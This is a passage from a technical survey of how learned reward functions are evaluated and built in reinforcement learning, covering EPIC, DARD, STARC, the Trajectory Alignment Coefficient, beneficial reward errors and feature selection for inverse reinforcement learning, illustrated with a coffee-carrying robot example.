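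The opposite mistake is harder to spot. Suppose a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, so it passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the worst of the three.

Gleave and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated maze, where a moving point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together. Two versions of the method produced policies that scored −5.43 and −5.05 under the ground-truth reward, about as good as the −5.19 of an agent trained on the ground truth. But new agents trained from scratch on the learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, so judging the rewards by the original policies alone would have missed the problem. The rewards were apparently reliable for the movements the original policies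 made, but not for the other movements a new agent tries as it learns.

### When two rewards are equivalent

Comparing two rewards directly avoids the need to train an agent, but the comparison has to ignore differences that don't affect behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number is one such difference. Another is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Together they give the following definition of equivalent rewards:

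R′(s, a, s′) = λR(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) − ψ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, λ is any positive number, and ψ is a potential, which assigns a number to every state.

For the coffee robot, let the potential be −10 for every metre between its hand and the destination, and suppose it starts 1.2 metres away. Without discounting, the shaping terms along a route add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, so every route gains 12. The returns of A, B, C and D change from −16, −9, −12 and −13 to −4, 3, 0 and −1, and their order stays the same.

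The rewards for individual seconds change, however. A second that brings the hand 0.3 metres closer, well away from the laptop, now earns 2 instead of −1. This immediate encouragement for going the right way is the purpose of shaping. A second that takes the hand 0.3 metres further away earns −4. If the designer rewarded approaching but didn't penalise retreating, the robot could move back and forth forever, gaining 2 and losing 1 each time. Ng and his co-authors proved that any added reward that isn't potential-based changes the best behaviour for some reward in some environment.

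### EPIC distance

Gleave and colleagues designed a measure that ignores both scaling and shaping, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The first step puts each reward into a standard form, which they call the canonically shaped reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random, and E is the average over those draws. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts a constant. Shaping changes these averages by exactly the amount that cancels its effect on the original reward.

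A world with two states, "away" and "goal", is small enough to check by hand. The original reward is 1 for every step that ends at the goal. The shaped version uses a potential of 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Away to away | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Away to goal | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Goal to away | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
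| Goal to goal | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, the average is 5 for leaving "away", −5 for leaving "goal", and 0 overall. The step from "away" to "goal" therefore becomes 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 = 0.5, the same as under the original reward.

The second step calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, which are single steps from one state to the next. The distance is

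D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Identical rewards have an EPIC distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and exact opposites 1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because it doesn't change the correlation. The two rewards in the table have a distance of 0, but they would be 0.38 apart without the first step.

EPIC can also detect differences that the rollout method misses. Gleave and colleagues describe two grid-world rewards that lead to the same route when every move succeeds. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 because one heavily penalizes falling off a cliff. If the floor becomes slippery, the best route under that reward keeps well away from the edge.

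A small distance limits the regret from optimising one reward instead of the other:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward for one step. K is the largest factor by which either reward's best policy makes a transition more often than the sample does, so it is lower when the sample covers those policies' behaviour well. The bound applies even in environments where nobody has tested the agent, provided the sample covers the relevant transitions, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and a distance of 0.01, it allows a loss of 16 times the typical one-step reward. If the sample is spread evenly over every conceivable transition in a six-by-six grid with four actions, K could be as high as 5,184, and the bound would be larger than any possible loss.

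EPIC did better in practice than the bound suggests. In the maze, rewards learned from direct labels and from comparisons had distances of about 0.04 and 0.07, and agents trained on them scored −5.47 and −5.57. The two adversarial rewards had much larger distances, 0.57 and 0.78, and new agents trained on them scored poorly. The first two rewards also remained far ahead when Gleave and colleagues moved the wall. This was a small test, though, with four learned rewards in one maze, and the labels and comparisons came from a program with access to the ground truth.

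Mirage, a reward built to test how the method fails, is identical to the ground truth except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, and expert movement almost never does. With a sample of random movement, Mirage had a distance of 0.017, which made it look better than either of the good learned rewards, but agents trained on it scored −30.4. A mixture of expert and random movement revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.40, because expert actions got the agent past the wall and random actions then led it off course.

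### Bringing in the environment: DARD and STARC

EPIC's random pairs of states include many physically impossible transitions. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that this is a serious problem for learned rewards. A home robot never teleports across a room, so a reward learned from its experience will assign an arbitrary value to doing so, and EPIC includes that value in its averages.

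Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to predict which states can follow which. It changes the standard form to

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term may still combine states that cannot follow one another, but those states are close together. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC.

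"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests DARD, a measure of the distance between two reward functions, in two simulations. In one, an agent has to reach a target while avoiding bouncing balls. One of the rewards tested there was equivalent to the ground truth for every possible transition and returned random noise for impossible ones. Agents trained on it did very well, but EPIC, an earlier distance measure, put it 0.64 from the ground truth, almost as far as an unrelated reward. DARD correctly gave a distance of 0.

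The other simulation was a robot arm reaching for a target. Agents trained on a reward learned from direct labels scored 82.3, and those trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored 32.8. With a sample of random movement, EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the ground truth, at 0.165 against 0.182. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances, 0.050 for the reward learned from labels and 0.064 for the one learned from comparisons, gave little indication of the size of the performance gap.

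DARD is suitable only if the environment works much the same way after deployment. It is also sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions have similar rewards, which is common for robots that act in very short time steps.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that DARD has no regret bound, and argue that EPIC's bound wrongly measures regret against the typical size of a reward. Losing one point is trivial if the best and worst policies are 1,000 points apart, but serious if they are 1.1 points apart. The typical size of a reward is not a reliable guide to this gap, because shaping can make individual rewards huge without changing it. Their family of measures, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), compares losses with the gap itself.

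A STARC measure has three steps. The first removes shaping, along with one further difference that has no effect on behaviour in a given environment. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, rewards of 2 and 0 for those outcomes are worth the same on average as a reward of 1 for both. One way to remove both differences is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is drawn from the states that can actually follow, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The second step rescales the result to a standard size, and the third measures the distance d between the two rescaled rewards.

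The resulting distance, d, gives upper and lower bounds on how much true reward an agent can lose by relying on the learned reward. Suppose the agent switches from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the learned reward. Its loss under the true reward is at most U × range × d, where the range is the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. Some switch of this kind always loses at least L × range × d. U and L are positive constants for the given environment and measure. A distance of zero therefore means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

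The lower bound matters because a measure without one can make a harmless reward look bad. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC can assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no reward distance can give a lower bound for arbitrary environments. For example, if the agent's actions don't affect what happens next, every policy may earn the same and no reward can do any harm. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, so a distance calculated for one environment may not hold for another.

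In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC measure. Changing how the last two steps measured size and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, but a similar change lowered EPIC's to 0.052. These technical choices can therefore matter more than the choice between EPIC, DARD and STARC.

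STARC is harder to use in a realistic environment, where the distance has to be estimated from samples. Skalse and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot arm, comparing the ground-truth reward with four others. A shaped version of the ground truth should have had a distance of zero, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the ground truth. These distances were in the right order, but the 0.90 alone would not have shown that the shaped reward was equivalent to the ground truth. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that estimating V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was meant to avoid.

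### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

All of these distances need a second reward for comparison, usually the ground truth, and outside benchmarks there rarely is one. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare the reward with a person's ranking of behaviours instead. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient runs from −1, for complete disagreement, to 1, for complete agreement:

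(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

Suppose a person correctly ranks the coffee robot's routes as B, C, D, A. If the designer leaves the laptop out of the reward function, the function ranks them A, C, B, D.

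| Pair | Person's choice | Higher return without the laptop term | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | B | A | No |
| A and C | C | A | No |
| A and D | D | A | No |
| B and C | B | C | No |
| B and D | B | B | Yes |
| C and D | C | C | Yes |

Two pairs agree and four disagree, so the coefficient is (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. With a laptop weight of −1.5, routes A and B both have a return of −9. Three pairs then agree, two disagree and one is tied, so the coefficient is 1/√30, or about 0.18.

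The coefficient treats all disagreements as equally serious. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten earns 4 on average and therefore ranks above a parked car. Most people would rank the parked car higher, but this is the only one of six pairs in the wrong order, so the coefficient is still fairly high at 0.67. The coffee robot's reward also has a coefficient of 0.67 when the laptop weight is −2.2, but there only the two worst routes are in the wrong order, and the robot still takes the best one.

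Even a perfect coefficient doesn't guarantee correct weights. A laptop weight of −3.8 ranks all four routes correctly, but it can lead the robot to choose the wrong route after the laptop moves.

Scaling never affects the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping doesn't either, as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of starting states. The condition matters because the amount shaping adds depends on the starting state. With the potential used earlier, route B gains 12 points, but a route that starts 0.3 metres from the destination gains 3. If that route had a return of −4 before shaping, it would beat B at first (−4 against −9) but lose to it after shaping (−1 against 3).

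### Does the coefficient help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning. The task was a version of the grid world in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Participants saw a ranking of 12 behaviours, with video clips, and then repeatedly had to choose the better of two reward functions. Every participant did this under three conditions: seeing the reward functions alone, with their coefficients, and with both the coefficients and a chart comparing the rankings.

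Participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient, 93% with it and 95% with the chart as well. Their average rating of the mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both. They also tended to finish sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison excludes the time needed to produce the ranking.

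This was a favourable test. The "expert" ranking came from the same measure that later graded the agents, so it contained no human error. The participants also only had to pick one of two rewards, rather than write one.

A second study comes closer to real design work. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had supplied the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. All participants could see the returns their current weights gave the clips, but only six could also see the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

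The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The reported figures for the five participants match what would happen if one person's reward worked every time and the other four never did. The coefficient also saved little work, since participants adjusted the weights an average of 44 times with it and 50 times without it.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a version that an algorithm can maximise directly. It replaces the all-or-nothing count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns. In three simulated control tasks, rewards learned this way matched or beat those learned with the standard Bradley–Terry method.

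### What each measure needs, and what it can miss

| Measure | What it compares the reward with | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance of a trained agent | Ground-truth reward or human judgement | A training run and a test environment |
| EPIC | Another reward | A sample of transitions |
| DARD | Another reward | A sample of transitions and a model of the environment |
| STARC | Another reward | Samples from the environment and estimates of V |
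| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | Human rankings | A set of behaviours to rank |

Any of these measures can fail to detect an omitted feature if the test cases are poorly chosen. If every sampled transition comes from a table with no laptop on it, a reward that ignores laptops will be at distance zero from one that penalises them. Similarly, if the person compares only B with D and C with D, the reward for time alone gets a perfect Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 1 instead of −1/3.

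The remedy is to include varied behaviour, which Muslimani and colleagues collect from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, coefficients based on 12 such behaviours correlated closely with those based on 1,200. This is encouraging for a small world with known features, but a real robot can behave in many more ways that matter.

Human rankings can reveal missing features that a comparison with a ground-truth reward would not. Designers usually write the ground-truth reward in a benchmark, and it may omit the same features as the reward under test. A person watching the robot can object when it carries a cup over a laptop, even if nobody has thought of a laptop feature.

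If no choice of weights brings the coefficient close to 1, the list of features may be incomplete, though careless rankings or a reward that isn't a weighted sum could also be the cause. For example, with travel time as the only feature, the highest coefficient any weight can achieve on the four routes is 1/3, and that requires rewarding the robot for being slow. The spacecraft study could not test whether features were missing, because it assumed that its eight features were sufficient.

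### Why a small error can still cause a large loss

Developers often check a learned reward by measuring its errors on data similar to its training data. Suppose the coffee robot spent only one second in every thousand near the laptop in the training data. A learned reward whose only error is missing the 5-point penalty has an average squared error of 0.025 on that data. A robot trained with this reward takes route A and spends a third of its time near the laptop. On that route, the average squared error is 8.3, more than 300 times as large.

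*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound for language models that captures this effect. The bound combines the reward model's error on its training data with an amplification factor, which grows as the trained language model produces answers that were rare in those data. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that a learned reward should be judged by the true value of the policy it produces, not by prediction error alone.

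### Why a less accurate reward can train faster

Equivalent rewards lead to the same best behaviour, but an agent may learn faster from one than from another. In Wulfe and colleagues' bouncing-balls simulation, a shaped version of the ground-truth reward was at distance zero from the original. Agents trained on the shaped version averaged 12.0 under the ground-truth reward, compared with 9.6 for agents trained on the original.

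*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found almost no connection between how close a reward program written by a language model was to the benchmark's own reward and how well it performed. The correlation between a program's EPIC distance from the benchmark's reward and the rank of its benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of simulated robot tasks and +0.08 on another, although it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks. Repeated revision improved the agents without bringing their rewards closer to the benchmark's. However, the distances were computed from transitions made by competent agents, so they may be a poor guide to the rewards an untrained agent receives while exploring.

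Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how an incorrect reward can speed up learning. They study policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning. In their simplified model, the score that determines an answer's probability changes at a rate of

probability of the answer × (its reward − the current average reward)

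Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all other answers have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.8. The best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018, while the mediocre answer's score rises at 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, almost nine times as fast. The mediocre answer soon has almost all the probability. The average reward is then close to 0.8, the best answer is even rarer than before, and learning almost stops.

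If the reward function wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the average reward is −0.98. The best answer's score now rises at a rate of about 0.02, while the mediocre answer's falls slightly. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact calculations instead of samples, and answers that don't influence one another's scores.

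Some errors make little difference, such as a wrong reward for an answer the model almost never gives. But a middling reward for a common bad answer can be harmful even if better answers earn more, because the model may keep giving the bad answer instead of learning a better one.

Shang and colleagues trained a small language model to follow two instructions at once, using either partial credit (half a point for each instruction) or an all-or-nothing reward (one point only for following both). When one instruction was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the initial difficulty of the instructions isn't enough to determine which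 reward is better.

These results are also relevant to how developers choose reward models for language models. The standard measure is ranking accuracy, the share of test cases in which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. Shang and colleagues revised this measure to ignore a mistake if the wrongly favoured answer still scores below the language model's current average, since training is unlikely to make such an answer more common. They trained four language models with 13 different reward models, using another reward model as the ground truth. The revised measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would produce the most improvement, but its correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

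## Selecting features by their statistics in demonstrations

A designer picks features by judgement. Given a set of candidate features and enough demonstrations, an algorithm can instead check whether each feature helps explain which trajectories an expert produces. A feature that passes this check is statistically relevant.

Under the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of a route's probability equals its return minus a constant, so the expert's choices carry information about the features in the reward. In the coffee robot's table, counting each of the four routes once, the correlation between seconds near the laptop and log probability is −0.78. With only four routes, an irrelevant feature would correlate at least this strongly about one time in five, which is why these methods need many demonstrations.

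A feature's statistical relevance in demonstrations can differ from how much the person giving them cares about it. For example, someone carrying coffee may care a great deal about not spilling it, but if they hold the cup equally upright on every trip, its tilt does not help explain which routes they take.

### Earlier work: combining given components

In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) started with a large collection of component features and joined the relevant ones with "and". "Near the laptop and cup is open" is a feature of this kind. On a simulated highway, their law-abiding expert drove at an average speed of 2.41, and the policy they learned from its demonstrations averaged 2.31.

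Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer from the data how many combinations to build, using a prior that favours few components. In one test, an agent moved around a grid of coloured objects. The true reward was 1 near both of two colours, −2 near only the first, and 0 otherwise. Their method produced four features, compared with 21 for Levine and colleagues' method. Two of the four matched the true rule exactly, and the other two involved a third colour that had no effect on the reward.

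In both methods, a person still supplies the components, so *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) classifies such work as selecting features rather than learning them.

### Polynomials as a candidate set

Baimukashev and colleagues, in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, generate the candidates from the state itself. They take every state variable, its square, and the product of every pair. A state with d variables then gives

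d + d(d + 1)/2

candidates. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the state has four variables: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The formula gives 4 + 10 = 14 candidates, made up of the four variables, their four squares and six products.

The features are polynomials because inverse reinforcement learning makes the agent's average feature values match the expert's. Suppose an expert keeps the pole within a few degrees of vertical, with an average angle of 0 and an average squared angle of 4. An agent that flips the pole between −30° and 30° also has an average angle of 0, but its average squared angle is 900, so the squared angle distinguishes the two. A variable's variance is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so an agent that matches both averages also matches the variance. If it also matches the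 average product of two variables, it matches their covariance, which measures how they vary together.

Two quite different behaviours can have the same means and covariances. Quadratic features also cannot represent a sharp boundary, such as a penalty that applies only within 0.3 metres of a laptop.

### From demonstrations to a ranking

Baimukashev and colleagues select from the candidates and then learn the weights in four steps:

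1. They estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bell curve on every recorded state and averaging the curves.
2. They multiply the densities of the states along each trajectory, P(τ) = P(s₁)P(s₂)…P(sₙ), and take the logarithm.
3. They total each candidate feature along each trajectory and measure how well that total alone predicts the log probability. They keep the candidates with the highest scores.
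4. They learn the weights of the chosen features by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which involves repeatedly training an agent.

The score in the third step is the F-statistic. For a single feature it is

F = (n − 2) r² / (1 − r²)

where n is the number of trajectories and r is the correlation. With 200 trajectories, a correlation of 0.3 gives an F of about 20 and a correlation of 0.1 gives 2. Only the last step involves training agents, so a longer candidate set adds little to the cost of selection.

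### Results on three control tasks

Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard tasks, CartPole, Pendulum and Acrobot. In Pendulum, the agent must swing a pendulum up and hold it there, and in Acrobot it must swing a two-link arm above a certain height. Experts trained on each task's true reward supplied 100 or 200 demonstrations. The scores below are average returns under the true reward over ten test runs, and higher is better.

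| Features in the reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random candidates | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected by F-statistic | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| None learned: agent trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The selected features were the only set that worked on all three tasks. On Pendulum, the differences between the selected, hand-picked and complete sets are too small to be meaningful, because returns there vary by about 90 between runs even for an agent trained on the true reward. The selected features' advantage over the hand-picked ones comes entirely from CartPole and Acrobot.

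A person chose the features in the hand-picked row, but the algorithm learned their weights, so this is not a test against a designer-written reward. The bottom row is closer to such a test because it uses the true rewards, which the benchmarks' designers wrote. Those rewards produced the best agents on every task, though the comparison favours them because they also determine the scores. They are very simple. CartPole's reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up, and Acrobot's is −1 for every step before the arm reaches the target height. The hand-picked row is evidence that people find it hard to choose features for imitating an expert, but not that they can't write a working reward for Acrobot, since the benchmark's designers had already written one.

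### Taking the order of states into account

Multiplying the densities of separate states ignores their order. Suppose an expert's hand spends half its time on each side of the table and changes sides on one step in ten. If the states were independent, any sequence of four states would have a probability of 1/16. In fact, staying on the left throughout has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36%, while the sequence left, right, left, right has a probability of 0.05%.

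Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, correct this by estimating how common each pair of consecutive states is:

log P(τ) = log P(s₁) + Σ [log P(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) − log P(sₜ)]

The method is unsupervised because it uses these log probabilities in place of the true rewards, which the algorithm never receives. The candidates now include products of up to three state variables, which gives 1,139 distinct candidates for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 17 state variables. The group also added trajectories from a barely trained agent and gave them low log probabilities, to provide a contrast with the expert for the ranking.

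The method was tested on four simulated walking and running robots, using 100 or 150 demonstrations for each. GAIL and AIRL are adversarial methods, which train a neural network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's and use the network's output to reward the agent.

| Reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State variables only | 1,222 | 1,157 | 4,923 | 1,681 |
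| Random candidates | 471 | 46 | −213 | −777 |
| Hand-picked features | 975 | 1,233 | 4,991 | 1,095 |
| Selected features | 2,110 | 3,108 | 5,514 | 2,236 |
| GAIL | 628 | 872 | 2,186 | −389 |
| AIRL | 1,289 | 1,856 | 5,264 | −1,189 |
| Expert | 2,901 | 4,242 | 6,806 | 1,970 |

With the selected features, agents reached 73% to 81% of the expert's score on the first three robots. On Ant, they scored above the expert, but the standard deviations are close to 1,000, so that lead is not meaningful. The true rewards depend on distance travelled and motor torque, neither of which was in the state, so the algorithm had to find substitutes such as velocity.

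The adversarial methods' scores look too low for the comparison to be fair. On Hopper, GAIL reached 22% of the expert's score. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) reports that GAIL reached 93% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward in Hopper, and 86% with only ten demonstrations. The experts and training set-ups differed, but a shortage of demonstrations is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

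A clearer advantage is that a person can read the result. The adversarial networks had 609 parameters, while the selected rewards had between 10 and 20. HalfCheetah's whole reward fits in a few lines:

R = (1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁)s₈
+ (0.31s₁ − 0.38s₂ − 0.83s₀s₂)s₆
− 1.24s₉² + 1.03s₁₀²s₅ + 0.57s₁s₃

Here s₈ is forward velocity, and every variable is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the other variables are at their averages, an extra standard deviation of forward speed adds 1.59 to the reward. Doubling the coefficient of s₈ raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09, so a designer can adjust the behaviour after learning. Other terms are harder to interpret, such as −0.38s₂s₆, which penalises a high s₂ when s₆ is above average and rewards it when s₆ is below average.

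Across 150 HalfCheetah trajectories, the correlation between the learned return and the true return was 0.78. All of these trajectories came from the expert, so as with the Mirage reward, the agreement may not extend to behaviour that the expert avoids.

### Are fewer features better?

The main argument for using a small set of features is that irrelevant ones reflect coincidences in the data. If seven of ten demonstrations happen to pass an apple on the left, a method that matches every feature average has to make the robot pass it on the left just as often. Among 1,139 irrelevant features, about 57 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. *Non-Convex Sparse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Monotone Inclusions* (2026) gives similar reasons for selecting features in reinforcement learning generally, including less overfitting and less sensitivity to outliers.

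The CartPole results support the argument, since agents trained with the selected features scored 455 and those trained with all 14 scored only 115. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise or spurious correlations caused the difference, but they didn't test this. On Pendulum and Acrobot, the two sets led to almost the same reward, but the selected features produced states distributed more like the expert's, as measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. The later study had no agents trained with all the candidates, so it can't show whether selecting features works better than using them all.

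In the highway experiment, Levine and colleagues ran one algorithm from two starting points. When it started with every feature, its law-abiding driver averaged a speed of 1.07. When it started with a single relevant feature and added others, the average rose to 2.41, the same as the expert's. But the short list of features missed some of what mattered, since the driver sometimes sped in the right-hand lane, which the expert did not do.

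A shorter list also weakens the guarantee that an agent matching the expert's feature totals earns the same return as the expert. With all 14 of CartPole's candidate features, the guarantee covers any reward that is quadratic in the state, and removing any of them narrows that set of rewards. More demonstrations usually reduce the noise in an irrelevant feature's weight, but they cannot restore a feature that the algorithm has already discarded.

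The poor results for random subsets show that a short list of features helps only when the features are ranked well. Ranking them well is harder when there are many candidates.

One alternative is to fit the weights together with an L1 penalty, a small penalty proportional to the sum of their absolute values, which pushes the weights of weak features to exactly zero. *Non-Convex Sparse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Monotone Inclusions* describes this as the most common approach to feature selection in reinforcement learning, though mainly for predicting returns rather than building rewards. Its advantage is that features can compensate for one another before any of them is dropped.

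### What the ranking can get wrong

The ranking treats common behaviour as rewarding behaviour, even though physics and starting positions make some states common whatever the expert wants. In Acrobot, every demonstration begins with the arm hanging down and ends as soon as it reaches the target height. Nearly all the recorded states are therefore ones the expert is trying to leave, and the true reward subtracts a point for each.

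Quadratic candidates can hide this problem. The logarithm of a bell-shaped density is a quadratic polynomial, so if the expert's states formed a single bell curve, quadratic features would predict the first method's log probabilities perfectly, even if the expert's reward had a completely different form. A good fit is therefore stronger evidence that the features describe which states the expert visits than that they explain why the expert visits them.

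Using pairs of states accounts for their order, but the estimated density still depends on the physics as well as the expert's choices. It also doubles the number of dimensions, to 34 for HalfCheetah and 54 for Ant, and kernel density estimates become unreliable as dimensions increase. Random starting states add another difficulty, because the constant that links return to log probability is the same only for trips with the same start. A robot that starts 0.3 metres from its destination earns more than one that starts 1.2 metres away, but this doesn't make its trip more probable.

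Scoring features one at a time can discard an essential feature. Across the coffee robot's four routes, travel time has a correlation of 0.28 with log probability. Because the two fastest routes also pass the laptop, this correlation is weak and has the wrong sign, suggesting that the expert prefers longer trips. An algorithm that kept only the higher-scoring feature would keep the laptop feature, and the robot would then be indifferent between route B, which takes 9 seconds, and route D, which takes 13. Together, the two features explain the log probabilities exactly.

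Baimukashev and colleagues defend scoring each feature separately. They argue that an ordinary regression on all the candidates would overfit, because there are far more candidates than trajectories, and that removing features one by one would take too much computation. They add that weight learning later accounts for interactions between features. It can correct the sign of the weight on travel time, but only if travel time ranks high enough to be selected.

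This approach assumes that the expert's behaviour varies in everything that matters, which is the assumption most likely to fail outside a simulator. If no demonstration table has a laptop on it, time near the laptop is always zero, and the ranking gives no reason to keep that feature. The feature is then left out of the reward, even though the demonstrations only failed to show how much it matters. Inverse reward design would have kept the laptop's weight uncertain and made the robot cautious. A feature can also be dropped because the expert is perfectly consistent, like the one who always holds the cup upright, although some methods treat low variation in a feature as a sign that the person is paying attention to it.

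Adding clumsy trajectories helps, but the method can still select the wrong features. Suppose the expert always takes route B and the clumsy agent always takes route A. Time near the laptop then separates the two perfectly, but so do travel time and any other difference between the routes. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, models that learned from corrections to a robot's path failed to identify closeness to the laptop as the relevant feature. They instead assigned high values to the area where the laptop and a cup had both started. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which trajectories happen to score well on a feature the demonstrator ignored. One response is to select features for their causal effect on the task rather than their correlation with behaviour.

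The experiments by Baimukashev and colleagues could not reveal much of this because their experts were agents trained on the true reward. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test human demonstrations or real robots. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and the available features inevitably miss some of what the expert cared about.

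### Newer methods without a fixed list

Sapora and colleagues use a language model to write reward functions without starting from a set of candidate features. The model reads expert and random trajectories and writes several functions as computer code. Each function is scored on how well it assigns high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. The model is then given the states that a function valued wrongly and rewrites the code, and the best functions are kept for the next round. Features are added or removed as the code changes, rather than selected in a single test.

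The method then trains an agent on the best program and adds the agent's trajectories to the negative examples. This addresses a weakness of ranking features in advance. If the first coffee reward omitted the laptop, the trained robot would carry the cup over it, and the next round would include that trajectory as a negative example. The method assumes that the agent's new behaviour is worse than the expert's, which becomes less true as the agent improves.

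On four simulated robots, agents trained on these programs scored 77% to 98% as much as agents trained on the true reward. Each reward took about 2,000 calls to a language model. With 200 demonstrations, GAIL did slightly worse on three robots but better on Humanoid, where it scored 6,521 against at most 5,921. Sapora and colleagues gave the language model no description of the tasks, but it may have recognised some of them from the data, because they are well-known benchmarks with public reward code.

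*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward from only five video demonstrations of a task such as opening a box. The system tracks points on the gripper and the objects, so the reward depends on their relative positions instead of the scene's appearance. A language model proposes the structure of the reward program, and a numerical search sets its thresholds and weights. In tests on a real robot arm, the same reward worked without retraining when the researchers changed the objects, their positions or the camera angle.

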